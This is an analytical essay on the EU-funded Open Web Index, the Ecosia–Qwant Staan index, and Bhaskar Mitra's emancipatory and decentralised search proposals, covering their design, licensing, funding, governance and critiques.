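Regulators can make Google share data or treat its rivals fairly, but Google still decides which pages go into its index. The European Union has also paid researchers to build an index that no search company owns. The idea is fairly old. *Why we need an independent index of the Web* (2014) points out that Google's users are limited by which pages it collects as well as by how it ranks them. An earlier European project, Quaero, tried and failed to rival Google and Yahoo, as the Austrian Academy of Sciences recounts in *European Search* (2023).

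OpenWebSearch.EU, which ran from September 2022 to February 2026, built only an index, the Open Web Index, and left it to others to build search engines on top. Common Crawl already offered a large free archive of web pages, but Hendriksen, Dinzinger and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Open Web Index* that it does not free developers from the terms set by the few firms that index the web at scale.

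### How the index works

OpenWebSearch.EU brought together 14 organisations in seven countries and received €8.5 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The University of Passau in Germany coordinated the project. The partners included three other universities, supercomputing centres in Germany, the Czech Republic and Finland, the German Aerospace Center, and CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva.

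No single institute could download and store much of the web, so the partners shared the work. Granitzer, Hayek and colleagues (2025), in *OpenWebSearch.eu*, describe the steps:

1. Crawlers at several data centres download pages. A central service at CERN, the frontier, keeps the list of known addresses and coordinates the crawlers.
2. Once a day, each centre processes the pages it downloaded the day before. Its software extracts the main text, detects the language, and notes details such as whether generative AI may use the page.
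3. The software indexes that day's pages in a standard format, CIFF, which several open-source search programs can read.
4. It divides the day's index into 300 to 450 parts, called shards, mainly by language, and stores them in a system that links the data centres.
5. Users choose the shards they want by date and language, and download them.

Daily processing takes a supercomputing centre about six and a half hours on four to six machines, a modest load for such a centre. The index has no ranking, so anyone who builds a search engine on it must decide what counts as a good result. It also has no record of what people click on.

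### Size and freshness

Figures for the size of the project's index differ. The project's closing release of August 2026 gives about 39 billion web addresses crawled and an index of 45 TiB (roughly 50 trillion bytes). Its status page, *OWI Stats*, gives 9.15 billion addresses and 35 TiB. *Fighting the Search Monopoly With an Open Source Index* (Rice, 2026), an interview with the project's coordinator, Michael Granitzer, gives 2.7 billion addresses indexed.

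Repeat visits to the same pages may explain much of the difference. The release and the status page both put the raw data at about 1.25 PiB. In the project's first test phase, an address took up 38 kilobytes on average, and at that size 1.25 PiB would hold about 37 billion downloads. The figure of 39 billion is therefore probably a count of downloads, including many repeats. The release's figures of 185 languages and 28 million hosts (roughly, websites) date from March 2024, according to the status page.

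Granitzer and colleagues cite an estimate, based on information from a lawsuit, that Google's index held about 400 billion pages in 2020.

| Figure for the Open Web Index | Addresses | Share of Google's 2020 index |
|---|---|---|
| Closing release, crawled | 39 billion | 10% |
| Status page, crawled | 9.15 billion | 2.3% |
| Rice, indexed | 2.7 billion | 0.7% |

The last row is probably the fairest comparison, since the others count addresses crawled. Granitzer told Rice that matching existing indexes would take 20 or 30 times the effort. According to CERN's *European project to make web search more open and ethical*, the project hoped in June 2025 to index 30% to 50% of the text-based web by the end of that year. The closing release gives no such share and acknowledges that the index is smaller than commercial ones.

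The index is also slow to refresh. In early 2026, 25 to 30 machines were crawling about 100 million addresses a day. At that rate, revisiting 2.7 billion pages takes 27 days, and revisiting 39 billion takes more than a year. A month's delay hardly matters for a page on pruning roses, but it makes the index useless for election results unless the crawlers visit news sites far more often than other sites. The project publishes each day's pages separately, so a search engine also has to merge the daily sets and find the latest copy of each page.

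### The index that Ecosia and Qwant are building

The German search engine Ecosia and the French search engine Qwant announced a commercial alternative to the Open Web Index in November 2024. Their joint venture, European Search Perspective, runs an index called Staan, which other companies can query through an API. Ecosia reports Staan's progress in queries answered, so its size cannot be compared directly with that of the Open Web Index. In 2025, Ecosia aimed to answer 30% of its French queries from Staan by the end of the year (Ecosia's *The internet just got better*). By 2026, Staan supplied results for most of Ecosia's French traffic and had gone live in Germany, where Ecosia hopes to answer most queries from it by the end of the year (Ecosia's *EUSP search results are now live in Germany*).

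*European search API staan fills gap left by Google and Microsoft* (ten Houten, 2026) reports that Staan's index is still far from complete, and that one of its biggest gaps is the lack of data on what users find important. The search data that the European Commission has ordered Google to share might help, but Google has asked an EU court to annul the order. The need for alternatives is growing because Microsoft closed Bing's API in 2025 and Google will close its Custom Search API on 1 January 2027.

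Staan does more than the Open Web Index to reduce dependence on Bing today, because people already get results from it. It has also gained from public buyers' interest in European products. *Google Search just lost a key market to a rival* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the European Parliament made Qwant the default search engine on its computers in June 2026, although officials can switch. But Staan belongs to two companies, and its customers receive results, whereas a researcher with access to the Open Web Index can inspect the index itself.

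### Who uses the Open Web Index

The project funded outside teams to try its index and tools, with mixed results. Developers at CERN used 2.59 million documents from the index to build Nooon, a search engine for knowledge about disability. An Austrian team used about 200,000 health websites from the index to build a search system that checks its results for bias. ZenLab, a Slovenian company, wanted to help small shops find product descriptions, but the index lacked the suppliers' websites it needed. OpenWebSearch.EU's *From shop counter to online catalogue* reports that ZenLab stopped using the index and collected the pages itself.

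An index of this size can support a specialist search engine if it covers the subject, but a general engine needs much more. Interviews with 11 potential customers for the project's market study found that they wanted an index comparable to commercial ones such as Bing's.

In one experiment, Dutch municipalities shared index data without sharing their documents. The ranking formula BM25 gives more weight to rare words, but a town with only a few thousand documents can't reliably estimate which words are rare. The search company Spinque therefore used word statistics from a larger collection to rank documents in a smaller one. In tests on public datasets, this raised the small collection's results slightly above the original baseline. Spinque has begun setting up the method for the town of Nieuwegein with statistics from Utrecht, but is still evaluating the benefit to users. The method uses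 the project's file format, CIFF, but not the web index itself, so it would still work if the index closed.

Researchers also use the index for experiments. *The Third International Workshop on Open Web Search (WOWS)* (2026), held at the main European conference on information retrieval, invited papers on building search engines collaboratively and ran a shared task called WOWS-Eval. Participants used the Open Web Index for retrieval and RAG experiments and practised evaluating search engines together. A separate annual Open Search Symposium includes lawyers and ethicists. Such experiments have mattered more since Bing closed its API, because a laboratory can keep a copy of the shards it used and rerun a test later. The index doesn't supply relevance judgments, however, so the dispute over human and model judges also applies to it.

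### How open the licence is

The index's terms are much stricter than its name suggests. OpenWebSearch.EU's *Open Web Index Licence (OWIL)* (2024) allows only personal, non-commercial and research use. Users must respect the copyright in every page and cover the project's costs if their use leads to a claim against it. The project can end anyone's access at any time, for any reason and without notice. The user must then destroy all copies and confirm this in writing within seven days. Registration requires either a login from B2Access, a European research service, or a Facebook or Google account, although the project is meant to reduce dependence on such companies.

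The project blames European law for the restrictions on commercial use. A crawler inevitably copies protected text and personal data, and *Legal Open euRopean wEb iNdex (LOREN)* (2026) analyses the resulting limits on storing and sharing web data. In June 2026 the project asked the European Commission to resolve the uncertainty over copyright. These legal problems explain why the project can't let everyone use the data as they like, but not why it needs the right to withdraw access for any reason.

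### From commodity to well-being

Neophytou and Mitra argue that people who debate openness pay too much attention to which parts of a system are public. They want to ask instead what an opening enables different people to do, and they borrow a framework from the economist Amartya Sen:

commodity → capability → functioning → well-being

A commodity is something a person has available, such as a staircase. A capability is the person's ability to achieve something with it. A functioning is "what he or she manages to do or be", such as reaching the next floor, and it may contribute to the person's well-being. Two people with the same staircase can have different capabilities if one of them uses a wheelchair. Similarly, publishing an index gives everyone the same commodity but not the same ability to use it.

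Neophytou and Mitra take the usual arguments for open search as the well-beings: digital sovereignty, meeting neglected needs, competition, better science, and justice and democracy. Working backwards, they identify three functionings that open search should make possible:

- **To critique.** People can study the system and find out whom it harms. This requires access to more than the code, since the harm may come from instructions to labellers or from the way the system earns money.
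- **To copy.** People can build their own systems from its parts. This is what the Open Web Index mainly offers.
- **To co-opt and co-construct.** Communities can change the shared platform itself.

They think copying is not enough to achieve justice. If Google shows sexualised results for searches about women of colour, a separate engine with better results does not help people who still use Google. Having every community build its own engine would also be wasteful. They therefore want communities to negotiate changes to a common platform. This proposal is part of Mitra's wider programme of emancipatory IR.

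The framework is useful because it identifies obstacles that a count of published files would miss. Neophytou and Mitra say that an open search project should also consider opening up its computing power, labour and governance. That is a lot to ask of a project with €8.5 million, but the LUMI AI Factory, a service built around a supercomputer in Finland, does part of it. It gives start-ups, small and medium-sized firms and academic researchers free computing time and free access to the index.

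The paper does not measure who gains which capability, so its argument is about what to look for. It also gives no rule for choosing between goals when money is short. Neophytou and Mitra note that a simple prototype may suit academics better than a full production system. A company would want the full system.

### The same index in three pairs of hands

Suppose a well-funded AI company, a university research group and a community of 20,000 minority-language speakers all have access to the same 45 TiB index.

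The AI company can download the whole index in about four and a half days over a connection of one gigabit per second. It has the engineers to merge the index with its own crawl and the processors to analyse every page. The licence is the only obstacle. CERN wrote in 2025 that the project was developing commercial options case by case, and a company with lawyers can negotiate one more easily than a small firm can. The company can copy more than anyone else, but it has little reason to examine the index for harm and doesn't need a vote on how the index develops.

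The university group can download a year of Dutch and German shards instead of the whole index, or query the data remotely, and apply for free computing time on LUMI. It can then build an experimental engine, compare ranking methods, and check which kinds of sites are missing. But it can't learn how millions of people react to search results, because the index comes without users.

Computing power isn't the main obstacle for the language community if its members want to search pages in their own language. They have a few laptops, and downloading the whole index at 50 megabits per second would take about three months. But the project's plain text averages about 5 kilobytes a page, so 20,000 pages in their language would take up about 100 megabytes, which fits on a phone.

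The index may not contain the community's pages. About 40% of the documents in the test phase were English, and for many languages the crawlers collected only a few. The project also didn't know how accurate its language detection was, so some of the community's pages could be in another language's shard. Even with the right pages, a volunteer has to turn index files into a working website and keep it running. If the speakers also want health advice from the wider web, they need far more data, and their lack of computing power becomes a serious problem.

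In Sen's terms, the licence stops the company from turning the commodity into a capability, whereas the community may receive a poor commodity to begin with. The community would gain most from being able to add its websites to the crawl, correct the language labels and use a search service that someone else hosts. The project's download tool lets users send corrected data back, which is a start on co-construction, but the licence gives them no say over what the project does with that data.

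### Who pays for it

A public index can weaken the power of search companies only if it lasts. OpenWebSearch.EU's grant came to about €2.4 million a year, and the EU's supercomputing programme also provided machine time. A full service would cost far more. OpenWebSearch.EU's *Market potential assessment of a European Open Web Index* (2024), a study by the consultancy Mücke Roth & Company, predicts a net benefit of €4 billion to €4.5 billion over ten years and up to €5.50 of benefit for every euro spent, which implies costs of about €1 billion.

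The consultants expect the index to earn back its costs in the fourth year, after a shortfall of up to €150 million. This holds only if societal benefits such as digital sovereignty count as income, and the consultants had to price those by analogy. In their worst case, with costs 50% higher and benefits halved, direct economic benefits alone fall almost €1.8 billion short of costs after ten years. The consultants worked closely with the Open Search Foundation, one of the project's partners, and a group that included project members settled the main assumptions by majority vote. The study makes a reasonable case for public subsidy but gives little reason to think the index could pay for itself. The project's closing release repeats the €4.5 billion figure without mentioning that the payback depends on societal benefits.

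The index therefore depends on public money, and its grant ended on 28 February 2026. Most of the partners have carried on as the Open Web Search initiative, which the Open Search Foundation largely coordinates, but in August they still had no search API or public search page and were looking for long-term funding. They have asked the European Commission for a permanent public-private body and a place in the EU's next long-term budget. Until they secure long-term funding, the index could gradually disappear for lack of money, without any government deciding to suppress it.

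There is no sign that the EU has tried to influence which pages the index contains, though it would have more reason to do so if millions of people relied on the index. In open projects, anyone who distrusts the management can usually take a copy and continue without it. The index's licence removes that protection, because the project can order people to destroy their copies.

### Large AI companies as free users

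Neophytou and Mitra warn that large companies can benefit from open projects and strengthen their dominance. They point to openly released AI models, whose economic benefits have still gone to the largest companies while small firms have struggled to compete. An open index could have the same result. Human-written text is becoming scarcer on the web and more valuable for training. OpenWebSearch.EU cites a Pew Research Center finding of August 2026 that AI had generated or processed 10% of English-language web content, and 35% of such content on sites published after 2022.

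The non-commercial licence prevents this, but it also shuts out the smaller companies that the project wants to help. Ecosia, for example, could not use the Open Web Index to replace Bing. Opening the index to everyone might help small search engines more than Google, which already has a much larger index and would gain little. A small search engine would gain the part it can't afford to build. The companies to worry about are rich AI firms without a complete index of their own, which could combine free public data with computing power that no small rival has.

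A licence could make large users pay, or require anyone who improves the data to share the improvements. Neophytou and Mitra have reservations about both, because reciprocal terms protect a project from exploitation but also deter some users. The market study assumed that small users would pay nothing and others would buy premium packages. That arrangement fits the problem better than a ban on all commercial use, but the project can't offer it until it settles the legal questions.

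### Does sovereignty hand control to governments?

Digital sovereignty means that a country or region can run its essential digital systems under its own laws, without depending on foreign companies. After the 2024 US election, Ecosia's head, Christian Kroll, told DW that Europeans had to make sure "that nobody can blackmail us". European Search Perspective says that two American companies answer 96% of European queries and a Russian one 3.5%. Microsoft showed the risk of this dependence when it gave users of Bing's API only three months to find a replacement.

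Efforts to reduce dependence on foreign search indexes can go too far if they give governments control over ranking. In March 2026 the venture wrote to the EU's heads of government and proposed that each country set up a national index and "a national ranking algorithm" (European Search Perspective's *European Initiative Offers to Establish Sovereign National Search Indices Across the EU* (2026)). It warned in its press release that economies could collapse within days if they lost access to foreign indexes, but it gave no evidence and has a commercial interest in the proposal. A national ranking algorithm might only be adapted to a country's language and hosted there, but a government that controlled it could also push critics down the results. Local ownership does not prevent state control, as Baidu in China and Yandex in Russia show.

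Granitzer replies that the problem is monopoly. He told Rice that he is troubled by how few companies control search, not by their size or nationality, and he compared the situation to a continent with one or two newspapers. This is a better argument than sovereignty because it would apply to a European monopoly too. But the project relies heavily on the language of sovereignty, which appears throughout its closing release and its funding appeals. Governments may well pay for sovereignty more readily than for competition, and then expect some control in return.

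Some features of the design would make state interference harder. The index has no official ranking, so a government can't change one setting and alter everyone's results. The data centres are in several countries. Each daily dataset has a log of changes, such as pages taken out for legal reasons, so outsiders can see when something has been removed.

The log does not cover pages that the crawlers never visited, and the order in which they visit pages affects what people can find. Researchers in Pisa and Glasgow, working for the project, compared two ways of setting that order in a simulation on 87 million pages. The traditional method, PageRank, favours pages that many important pages link to. The other used a small language model to estimate which pages had useful text. It gave better results than PageRank for questions in ordinary language and about the same for keyword queries. With either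 method, the crawl order determines which pages every search engine built on the index can show. Someone who controlled the queue of pages to visit could leave out a region's newspapers without deleting anything.

The project has planned for some of this. CORDIS's *Piloting a Cooperative Open Web Search Infrastructure to Support Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, the EU's official record, describes an ethical framework and a model for governing a future index, including oversight. Whether that oversight could resist a government would depend on who appoints the overseers and whether the index's funders can replace them. The partners are still working out what kind of organisation will run the index.

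## Emancipatory information retrieval and community control of platforms

OpenWebSearch.EU set out to make Europe less dependent on foreign search companies. Mitra has the broader aim of search systems that help people resist oppression, whether by a foreign company or their own government. Mitra and colleagues point out that about 85% of the world's people live in the global south. Those people would gain little if the United States, the EU, China and Russia each ran a search system and everyone else had to choose among the four. Mitra and colleagues would still like to cooperate with the builders of the Open Web Index, because digital sovereignty attracts funding that emancipation does not, and some of the technology could serve both.

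In *Emancipatory Information Retrieval*, Mitra defines emancipatory IR as research and design work on search that aims to "challenge all forms of human oppression" and is part of wider political movements. His examples of oppression include colonialism, racism, patriarchy, caste, transphobia, religious persecution and discrimination against disabled people. He would measure success by changes in people's lives instead of scores on a test collection.

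### Three tasks from sociology

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright gave what he called emancipatory social science three tasks: to diagnose what is wrong with society, work out viable alternatives, and explain how to achieve them. Mitra adapts these tasks to search. For example, a person searching for help against eviction might find companies that prey on tenants. Diagnosis would establish how often this happens and to whom. An alternative might be a search engine that tenants' groups help to run. The explanation, or theory of change, would have to cover who pays for that engine, why tenants would use it, and what happens if the companies sue.

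Mitra goes furthest with diagnosis. He deliberately describes no particular future, because he wants researchers to imagine it together with activists, lawyers, artists and people who have experienced oppression. His most concrete step is a series of workshops to build a community of researchers, find money and protect members from reprisals. That might change a research field, but a theory of change for search itself would need a longer chain:

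1. Communities and researchers build a platform that no company or government can capture.
2. Enough people use it to matter.
3. It stays independent of its funders and of the state.
4. What people find there helps them act against oppression.

Mitra and colleagues list eight problems for such a platform, most of which concern steps 1 and 3. One is how to survive commercial competition, but none is directly about winning users from Google. Since most people never change their default search engine, step 2 may well be the hardest.

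### What the projects would involve

Mitra's project on surveillance targets the click records that commercial search engines rely on. He wants ranking methods that work without them, stricter consent, and techniques such as homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. He also asks researchers to refuse government and security funding for dual-use work. Better search across languages, for example, can help a migrant read an official website and help an intelligence agency watch foreigners.

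This project conflicts with one remedy for Google's dominance. The American and European orders weaken Google by making it share its records of searches and clicks with other firms. Even with the names removed, this gives more firms data collected through surveillance. Mitra lists safeguards against both capture and surveillance but does not say which should take priority when they conflict.

On manipulation, he wants researchers to gather evidence against persuasive AI and oppose work on it before it becomes normal. He worries about generated characters in advertisements that take on a marginalised identity and say things that real members of that group would reject.

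The project on unequal outcomes would design fair ranking methods and also check whether companies use them. Mitra thinks a company that pays for fairness research and never applies it is only buying a better reputation. In *Search and Society*, Mitra notes that search companies often have demographic details only for users who sign in, who tend to be loyal and much more satisfied than other users. A company's own audit may miss much of the harm if it covers only these users.

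Under the heading of teaching, Mitra suggests that searchers could add context to results for one another, and that groups of experts could annotate results on contested subjects. He also proposes that platforms share revenue with local newsrooms, which would address the loss of clicks to AI answers more directly than most of his other proposals.

The project on costs covers energy, water, land, the unpaid use of writers' work, and the low-paid people who label data. Mitra doubts that efficient models will solve the problem because of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency may lead people to use something so much more that total consumption rises. If a new model halves the energy per query but people send three times as many queries, energy use rises by half. Mitra also counts human annotation among the costs, so replacing model judges with people would not resolve his concerns.

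### Research questions for decentralised search

In a decentralised search system, many independently run computers share the work, and no one owner can alter everyone's results. Mitra asks what new problems this creates for indexing and ranking, and adds moderation, blocking and commercial exploitation in slides for a talk. Engineers have already worked on some of these problems.

The first question about indexing is how a searcher finds a page that only a few computers know about. In *SwarmSearch* (Gregoriadis, Chotkan and colleagues, 2025), each computer trains a small language model that produces the addresses of suitable pages. The searcher's program sends the query to several computers, which each return perhaps five or ten addresses with scores, and adds up the scores for each page. A page that three computers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets a total of 1.0, so it ranks above a page that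 only one computer returned, with a score of 0.6. This favours popular pages. A page in a minority language, which perhaps two computers know, may never come up unless the program asks one of them.

The design is a small-scale version of the 2021 proposal by Metzler and colleagues to replace the index with a model, and it presumably has the same difficulty with deletion. If a court orders the removal of someone's medical records, thousands of models may have learned the records' address. A government that wanted to remove a dissident's article would face the same difficulty.

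Ranking is more vulnerable, because malicious participants can corrupt a system that learns from strangers. Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems*, simulated 100 computers that each trained a ranking model on their own user's clicks. After every search session, a computer sent its model to seven others, which blended it into their own. When 20 of the 100 sent deliberately bad models, one kind of attack cut the other 80 computers' average nDCG@10 from 0.42 to 0.09 after 30,000 sessions.

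Their defence, RankGuard, uses each person's private click history as a test. For every past query, the computer calculates X, the amount by which the received model explains that person's clicks better than the current one, after correcting for people's habit of clicking whatever is on top. Over n past queries it then computes

t = √n × (mean of X) / (standard deviation of X)

α = σ(κt)

new model = (1 − α) × current model + α × received model

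Here σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and κ sets how sharply the weight changes with t. Suppose there are 100 past queries and the received model is better by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then t = 10 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 2. With κ = 1, the received model gets a weight of 0.88. If it had been worse by the same amount, its weight would be 0.12, and a larger κ would bring that close to zero.

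RankGuard beat the other defences in most of the simulations, including some against an attack tailored to it. But Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues concentrated on attacks that spoil results for everybody. A government would more likely spread a model that ranks recipes and train times well but pushes down pages about one protest. Such a model might pass RankGuard's test, since few people's click histories include that protest. The defence also assumes that each computer receives models from a fair sample of the others. This fails if one attacker runs thousands of fake computers.

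RankGuard's way of protecting people from manipulation also works against the teaching Mitra hopes for. RankGuard accepts whatever fits a person's past clicks, so a model that showed people unfamiliar views would do badly unless they already clicked on such views.

Platforms without a single owner would still need moderation. Mitra and colleagues accept that all platforms moderate and that some material, such as images of child abuse, must be removed quickly. They also recognise that the means of removing it quickly can be used for censorship. Apple took down an app for tracking US immigration agents after the White House asked it to, and the single owner of an app store can do this in a moment. One research question is therefore how many independent operators should have to agree before a page is removed everywhere. If one is enough, a government can censor a page by threatening that operator,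 but requiring a majority would keep abusive material up longer. Different rules for different kinds of material might help, but somebody would have to decide which kind each page belongs to.

### The liberal and the critical frame

In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices*, Mitra argues that most research on the social effects of search uses a liberal frame, one based on individual rights, equality and free speech. "Liberal" in this sense has little to do with the American left. Researchers who use this frame try to give a system good properties, such as fairness or transparency, without saying what kind of society the system should serve. Mitra prefers a critical frame, in which researchers start by imagining a society without domination and then ask how search could help bring it about. This frame draws on critical theory, a tradition of studying power relations in order to change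 them, and on feminist, anti-racist and decolonial thought.

The two frames would produce different results pages for an image search for "CEO". If the results show mostly white men, a researcher in the liberal frame would reorder the images so that women and people of colour appear more often. The researcher would have to choose a target share. Matching women's present share of chief executives would reproduce the inequality, while matching their share of the population would misrepresent who runs companies today. Either choice is political, which supports Mitra's claim that the liberal frame has undeclared politics. Mitra would instead use space on the page to teach how societies have erased and undervalued the work of women and people of colour, with material by feminist, queer and anti-racist scholars, activists and artists.

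Mitra's *Search and Society* ranks society's needs above those of searchers and publishers, and puts the needs of the system's owner last. On this view, a search engine can show history material to a person who only wants a picture for a presentation. This departs a long way from ordinary relevance judgments, which consider only the searcher. The history material may also fail to change what people believe. A researcher could randomly show people the usual images, the reordered ones, or the history material, and later test what they believe about who can run a company. If the third group scrolled past the material, Mitra's page would have taught them nothing and served them worse.

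Mitra's other example is a pair of on-topic articles about the American civil rights movement, one anti-racist and the other white supremacist. One fairness rule in IR requires that equally relevant documents get equal exposure on average. Suppose 60 of every 100 searchers look at the first result and 30 look at the second. To comply, an engine must put each article first half of the time, so that each gets 45 views per 100 searches. Half of all searchers would then get the white supremacist article as their top result. He calls this kind of even treatment "algorithmic bothsidism".

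The example refutes the rule as stated, but a liberal can easily reply that a search engine can count accuracy and source authority as part of relevance, and that a white supremacist history of the civil rights movement would score poorly on both. Liberals also have their own reasons to reject white supremacy, since it denies equal rights. A harder case would be two accurate articles that disagree about affirmative action. Mitra's principle seems to imply that the one more sympathetic to the oppressed deserves more exposure, and many people who oppose racism would object to a search engine that worked this way.

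Mitra does not want the platform to score each article for its value to society, because whoever controlled the score would decide what speech is acceptable. This fear is sensible, given how xAI has changed Grok's answers. He wants communities to deliberate about such questions within the search system, but he offers no rule for ordering the two articles in the meantime.

Mitra's criticism of fairness research is stronger on data. To treat groups equally, a search engine needs to have data on who belongs to which group. Researchers usually reduce race or gender to a few fixed categories, which ignores the groups' different histories. This approach also requires large databases of people's identities, which a hostile government could use to find the people the research was meant to protect. Mitra does credit the liberal research with bringing together the people who now debate these questions,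 and he worked on fair ranking himself for years.

### Freire's teacher and the technologist

The critical frame leaves open who should do the work. Mitra and colleagues look for an answer in *Pedagogy of the Oppressed* (1968), by the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire. Freire criticised what he called the banking concept of education, in which a teacher deposits knowledge in students who receive, memorise and repeat it. He wanted teachers to pose problems from the students' lives and work on them with the students, so that students would come to understand their oppression and act against it. He believed that liberation could not be a gift from someone else.

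Mitra and colleagues see the same relation between technologists and users. Technologists imagine, build and govern a platform, and users take what they are given. In this account, even skilled people are users if they need someone's permission to change the system. A well-meaning engineer who makes results fairer does not change this relation, so Mitra and colleagues criticise the idea of technologists as liberators, including in their own earlier work.

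They call their alternative Freirean design. Technologists would present a technology's risks to the people it affects as problems to discuss, and would build platforms that those people can change. They would do this through underdesign, deliberately leaving parts of the system unfinished so that communities can make their own ranking components, moderation services or ways of presenting information.

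Designers have involved users for decades, and Mitra and colleagues distinguish their proposal from three existing approaches.

| Approach | When users take part | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|
| Participatory design | During the design, which usually has an end | Designers, who can turn down users' proposals |
| Participatory action design research | In repeated rounds of inquiry and design | Researchers and community together, though technologists tend to keep the last word |
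| Metadesign | Throughout the system's life | Users, within limits that professional designers set |
| Freirean design | Throughout, including the decision what to build | Communities, without a central owner's approval |

Suppose a tenants' group wants search results to warn about companies that exploit people facing eviction. In participatory design, the group attends workshops, the search company's designers build a warning label, and the group has to ask again when the exploitative companies change their names. In metadesign, the group gets a tool for writing and updating labels itself, but the search company decides where labels may appear. In Freirean design, the group builds its own warning service on the platform, and other groups can use it, combine it with theirs or build a rival.

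Underdesign comes from metadesign, so the real difference is that no owner has a veto. Mitra and colleagues have good reason to care about this, because companies can consult people, use their knowledge and change nothing. They quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "I participate, you participate" and so on, ending with "they profit". But people who are allowed to build still need time, money and servers. Mitra and colleagues suggest paying participants, and cite Brazilian favelas as evidence that poor communities already adapt technology for their own purposes. They concede that adapting a device is much easier than adapting an online service.

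They also discuss four tensions in the proposal, the first of which is speed. If every community had to agree with every other, 10 communities would have 45 pairs to coordinate and 100 would have 4,950. Mitra and colleagues reply that communities would mostly work independently and combine parts of one another's work without asking permission, as open-source programmers do. They call this speculation. It works better for features than for rules, because a platform can offer five versions of a warning label but needs a single policy on images of child abuse.

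A second tension is between a platform and a protocol, a set of shared technical rules that lets separate services work together. Protocols are harder to capture, but competition between services does not by itself help the weakest groups. The third is between freedom of choice and ease of use, because users who are given more choices also have to make them. The last is between justice and the law. Mitra and colleagues want the platform to respect the law "where possible" while putting human rights and social justice first. This would be a serious practical problem, since breaking the law would give any government a ready reason to shut the platform down.

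### Who decides who is oppressed?

There is little published criticism of Mitra's programme. The closest is Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, which is from a neighbouring field and does not name him. They describe six rival conceptions of justice, which differ on what people are owed and on what basis: capitalism, socialism, fundamental rights, utilitarianism, communitarianism and social justice. They use "social justice" narrowly to mean that groups, especially marginalised ones, can voice their own needs and have them met, which is close to Mitra's position.

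One of Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka's cases is gentrification, where reviews and listings can make a neighbourhood fashionable while its residents can no longer afford to live there. On the fundamental rights view, everyone should have an equal chance to describe the place. On the social justice view, the residents under threat should get a louder voice. A utilitarian would give the newcomers' welfare the same weight as the residents'. A search engine that ranks pages about the neighbourhood has to follow one of these views, even if its designers don't realise it. Mitra would agree, but he would add that one of the views is right, whereas Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka decline to choose between them.

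The harder problem is that Mitra's definition does not specify whose claim comes first when oppressed groups disagree. His list of oppressions includes both religious persecution and transphobia. A persecuted religious minority might want pages about transgender people removed from its part of the platform, even though some of its own members are transgender.

Mitra and colleagues answer that communities should negotiate such questions rather than have anyone settle them for everyone, because oppression takes different forms in an American inner city, a favela in Rio and a settlement in Kolkata. But they also want critical scholarship to guide the negotiation, so that people can tell real oppression from false claims of victimhood. These two answers can conflict. If the religious minority votes to remove the pages and critical scholars condemn the vote, following the vote could leave transgender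 members without protection, while following the scholarship would make the scholars into the liberators whom Freire warned against. A fairly liberal solution, a short list of rights that no vote can override, would help.

Mitra's view of pluralism has shifted. In *Search and Society* he rejected any single social ideology for IR and asked for many visions. In *Towards Critical IR Theories and Practices* he writes that the critical frame should not become one alternative among several, and calls for "a unified critical approach". He may mean to allow many visions within the critical tradition, but that still leaves out most of the six conceptions of justice.

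Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka fear that a field with one dominant view of justice will enter a spiral of silence, in which people who disagree say less, so they seem fewer and find it even harder to speak up. They cite Pippa Norris's finding that political scientists felt less able to speak when their views clashed with the dominant culture, whether it leaned left or right. Nobody seems to have measured this in IR. In their workshop proposal, *Justice, Emancipation, Democracy, and Information Access (JEDI)*, Mitra, Mckay and colleagues (2026) say they will ask people to leave if they debate whether any group deserves justice. That rule still allows argument about what justice requires, though a cautious person might avoid that too.

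### Political commitment and scientific method

This programme is compatible with science as long as its political commitments guide which questions researchers ask and not what they find. Medical researchers want patients to recover but can still find that a drug fails. Similarly, a researcher can choose a question out of solidarity with tenants and still report that the tenants' search engine helped nobody. Mitra adds that so-called neutral research also makes political choices, and that rigour includes being open about one's values and concepts. He publishes a statement of his own background, and says he left Microsoft after 19 years over Big Tech's practices, above all what he describes as its complicity in genocide in Gaza.

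Mitra also wants researchers to test theories in the real world and measure them by concrete emancipatory outcomes. This would answer the objection if he said which outcomes would show that an idea had failed, but so far he has not. He also writes that rigorous scholarship "cannot emerge from a reactionary understanding of our world". This goes too far, because it judges work by the author's politics before looking at the evidence. If a conservative showed that community moderation silences women, for example, Mitra would need to know that.

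### A platform open to everyone

Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that oppressors, as well as the oppressed, can use the opportunity to change a platform. They propose democratic governance with effective enforcement. That protects against a small hostile group, but a large one could win the vote. Because open software lets anyone run a copy, a racist movement could also leave, use the code to build its own search engine and ignore the platform's rules. Others could not stop it, although they could refuse to connect to it.

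Mitra and colleagues propose copyleft licences, which require people to share their changes. These would restrain companies but not a movement that is happy to publish its code, so the risk remains. However, a hostile owner can already change a centralised platform for all its users at once, as the changes to Grok have shown, whereas a hostile community on a decentralised platform would mainly control its own part of the network.

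### The record so far

No published work describes a search platform built by Freirean design. Mitra and colleagues concede that it is hard to predict how the method would scale until someone tries it. The JEDI workshop in July 2026 was meant to produce a manifesto, and ASIS&T, the information science association, listed another workshop for November to produce a research manifesto. Mitra and colleagues would reply that communities have to shape the design from the beginning, so researchers should not arrive with a finished system. That is consistent with Freire, but someone would still have to set up and run the first platform.

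Decentralised search engines exist but have not done well, as Gregoriadis and colleagues recount in *SwarmSearch*. YaCy, which dates from 2004, relies on volunteers and is of much lower quality than commercial engines. IPFS-Search covered a decentralised storage network but used central servers, and closed when its first funding ran out. Presearch is free and funded by advertising, but depends on a central gateway. The Graph resists spam by charging for each query, but most people will not pay for what they can get free elsewhere. Systems that pay contributors attract spam from people who want the money.

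These failures share a cause. Central engines can learn from a huge number of users and sell advertisements to pay for it. SwarmSearch would rely on voluntary Bitcoin donations, which each user's program would divide among the computers that had been most useful to that person. In simulations, the system coped with half the computers being hostile, but simulations cannot show whether enough people would donate.

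Decentralised social media offers a better precedent, with reservations. When many people left Twitter for Mastodon in 2022, they had to pick one of many independently run servers, and a good number felt unable to judge which to trust. Outside developers, however, have used the protocol behind the social network Bluesky to build services for blogging, scientific preprints and photo sharing. This shows that people do build on a system that allows it, but these people were developers, and Freirean design requires that the tenants' group be able to build too.

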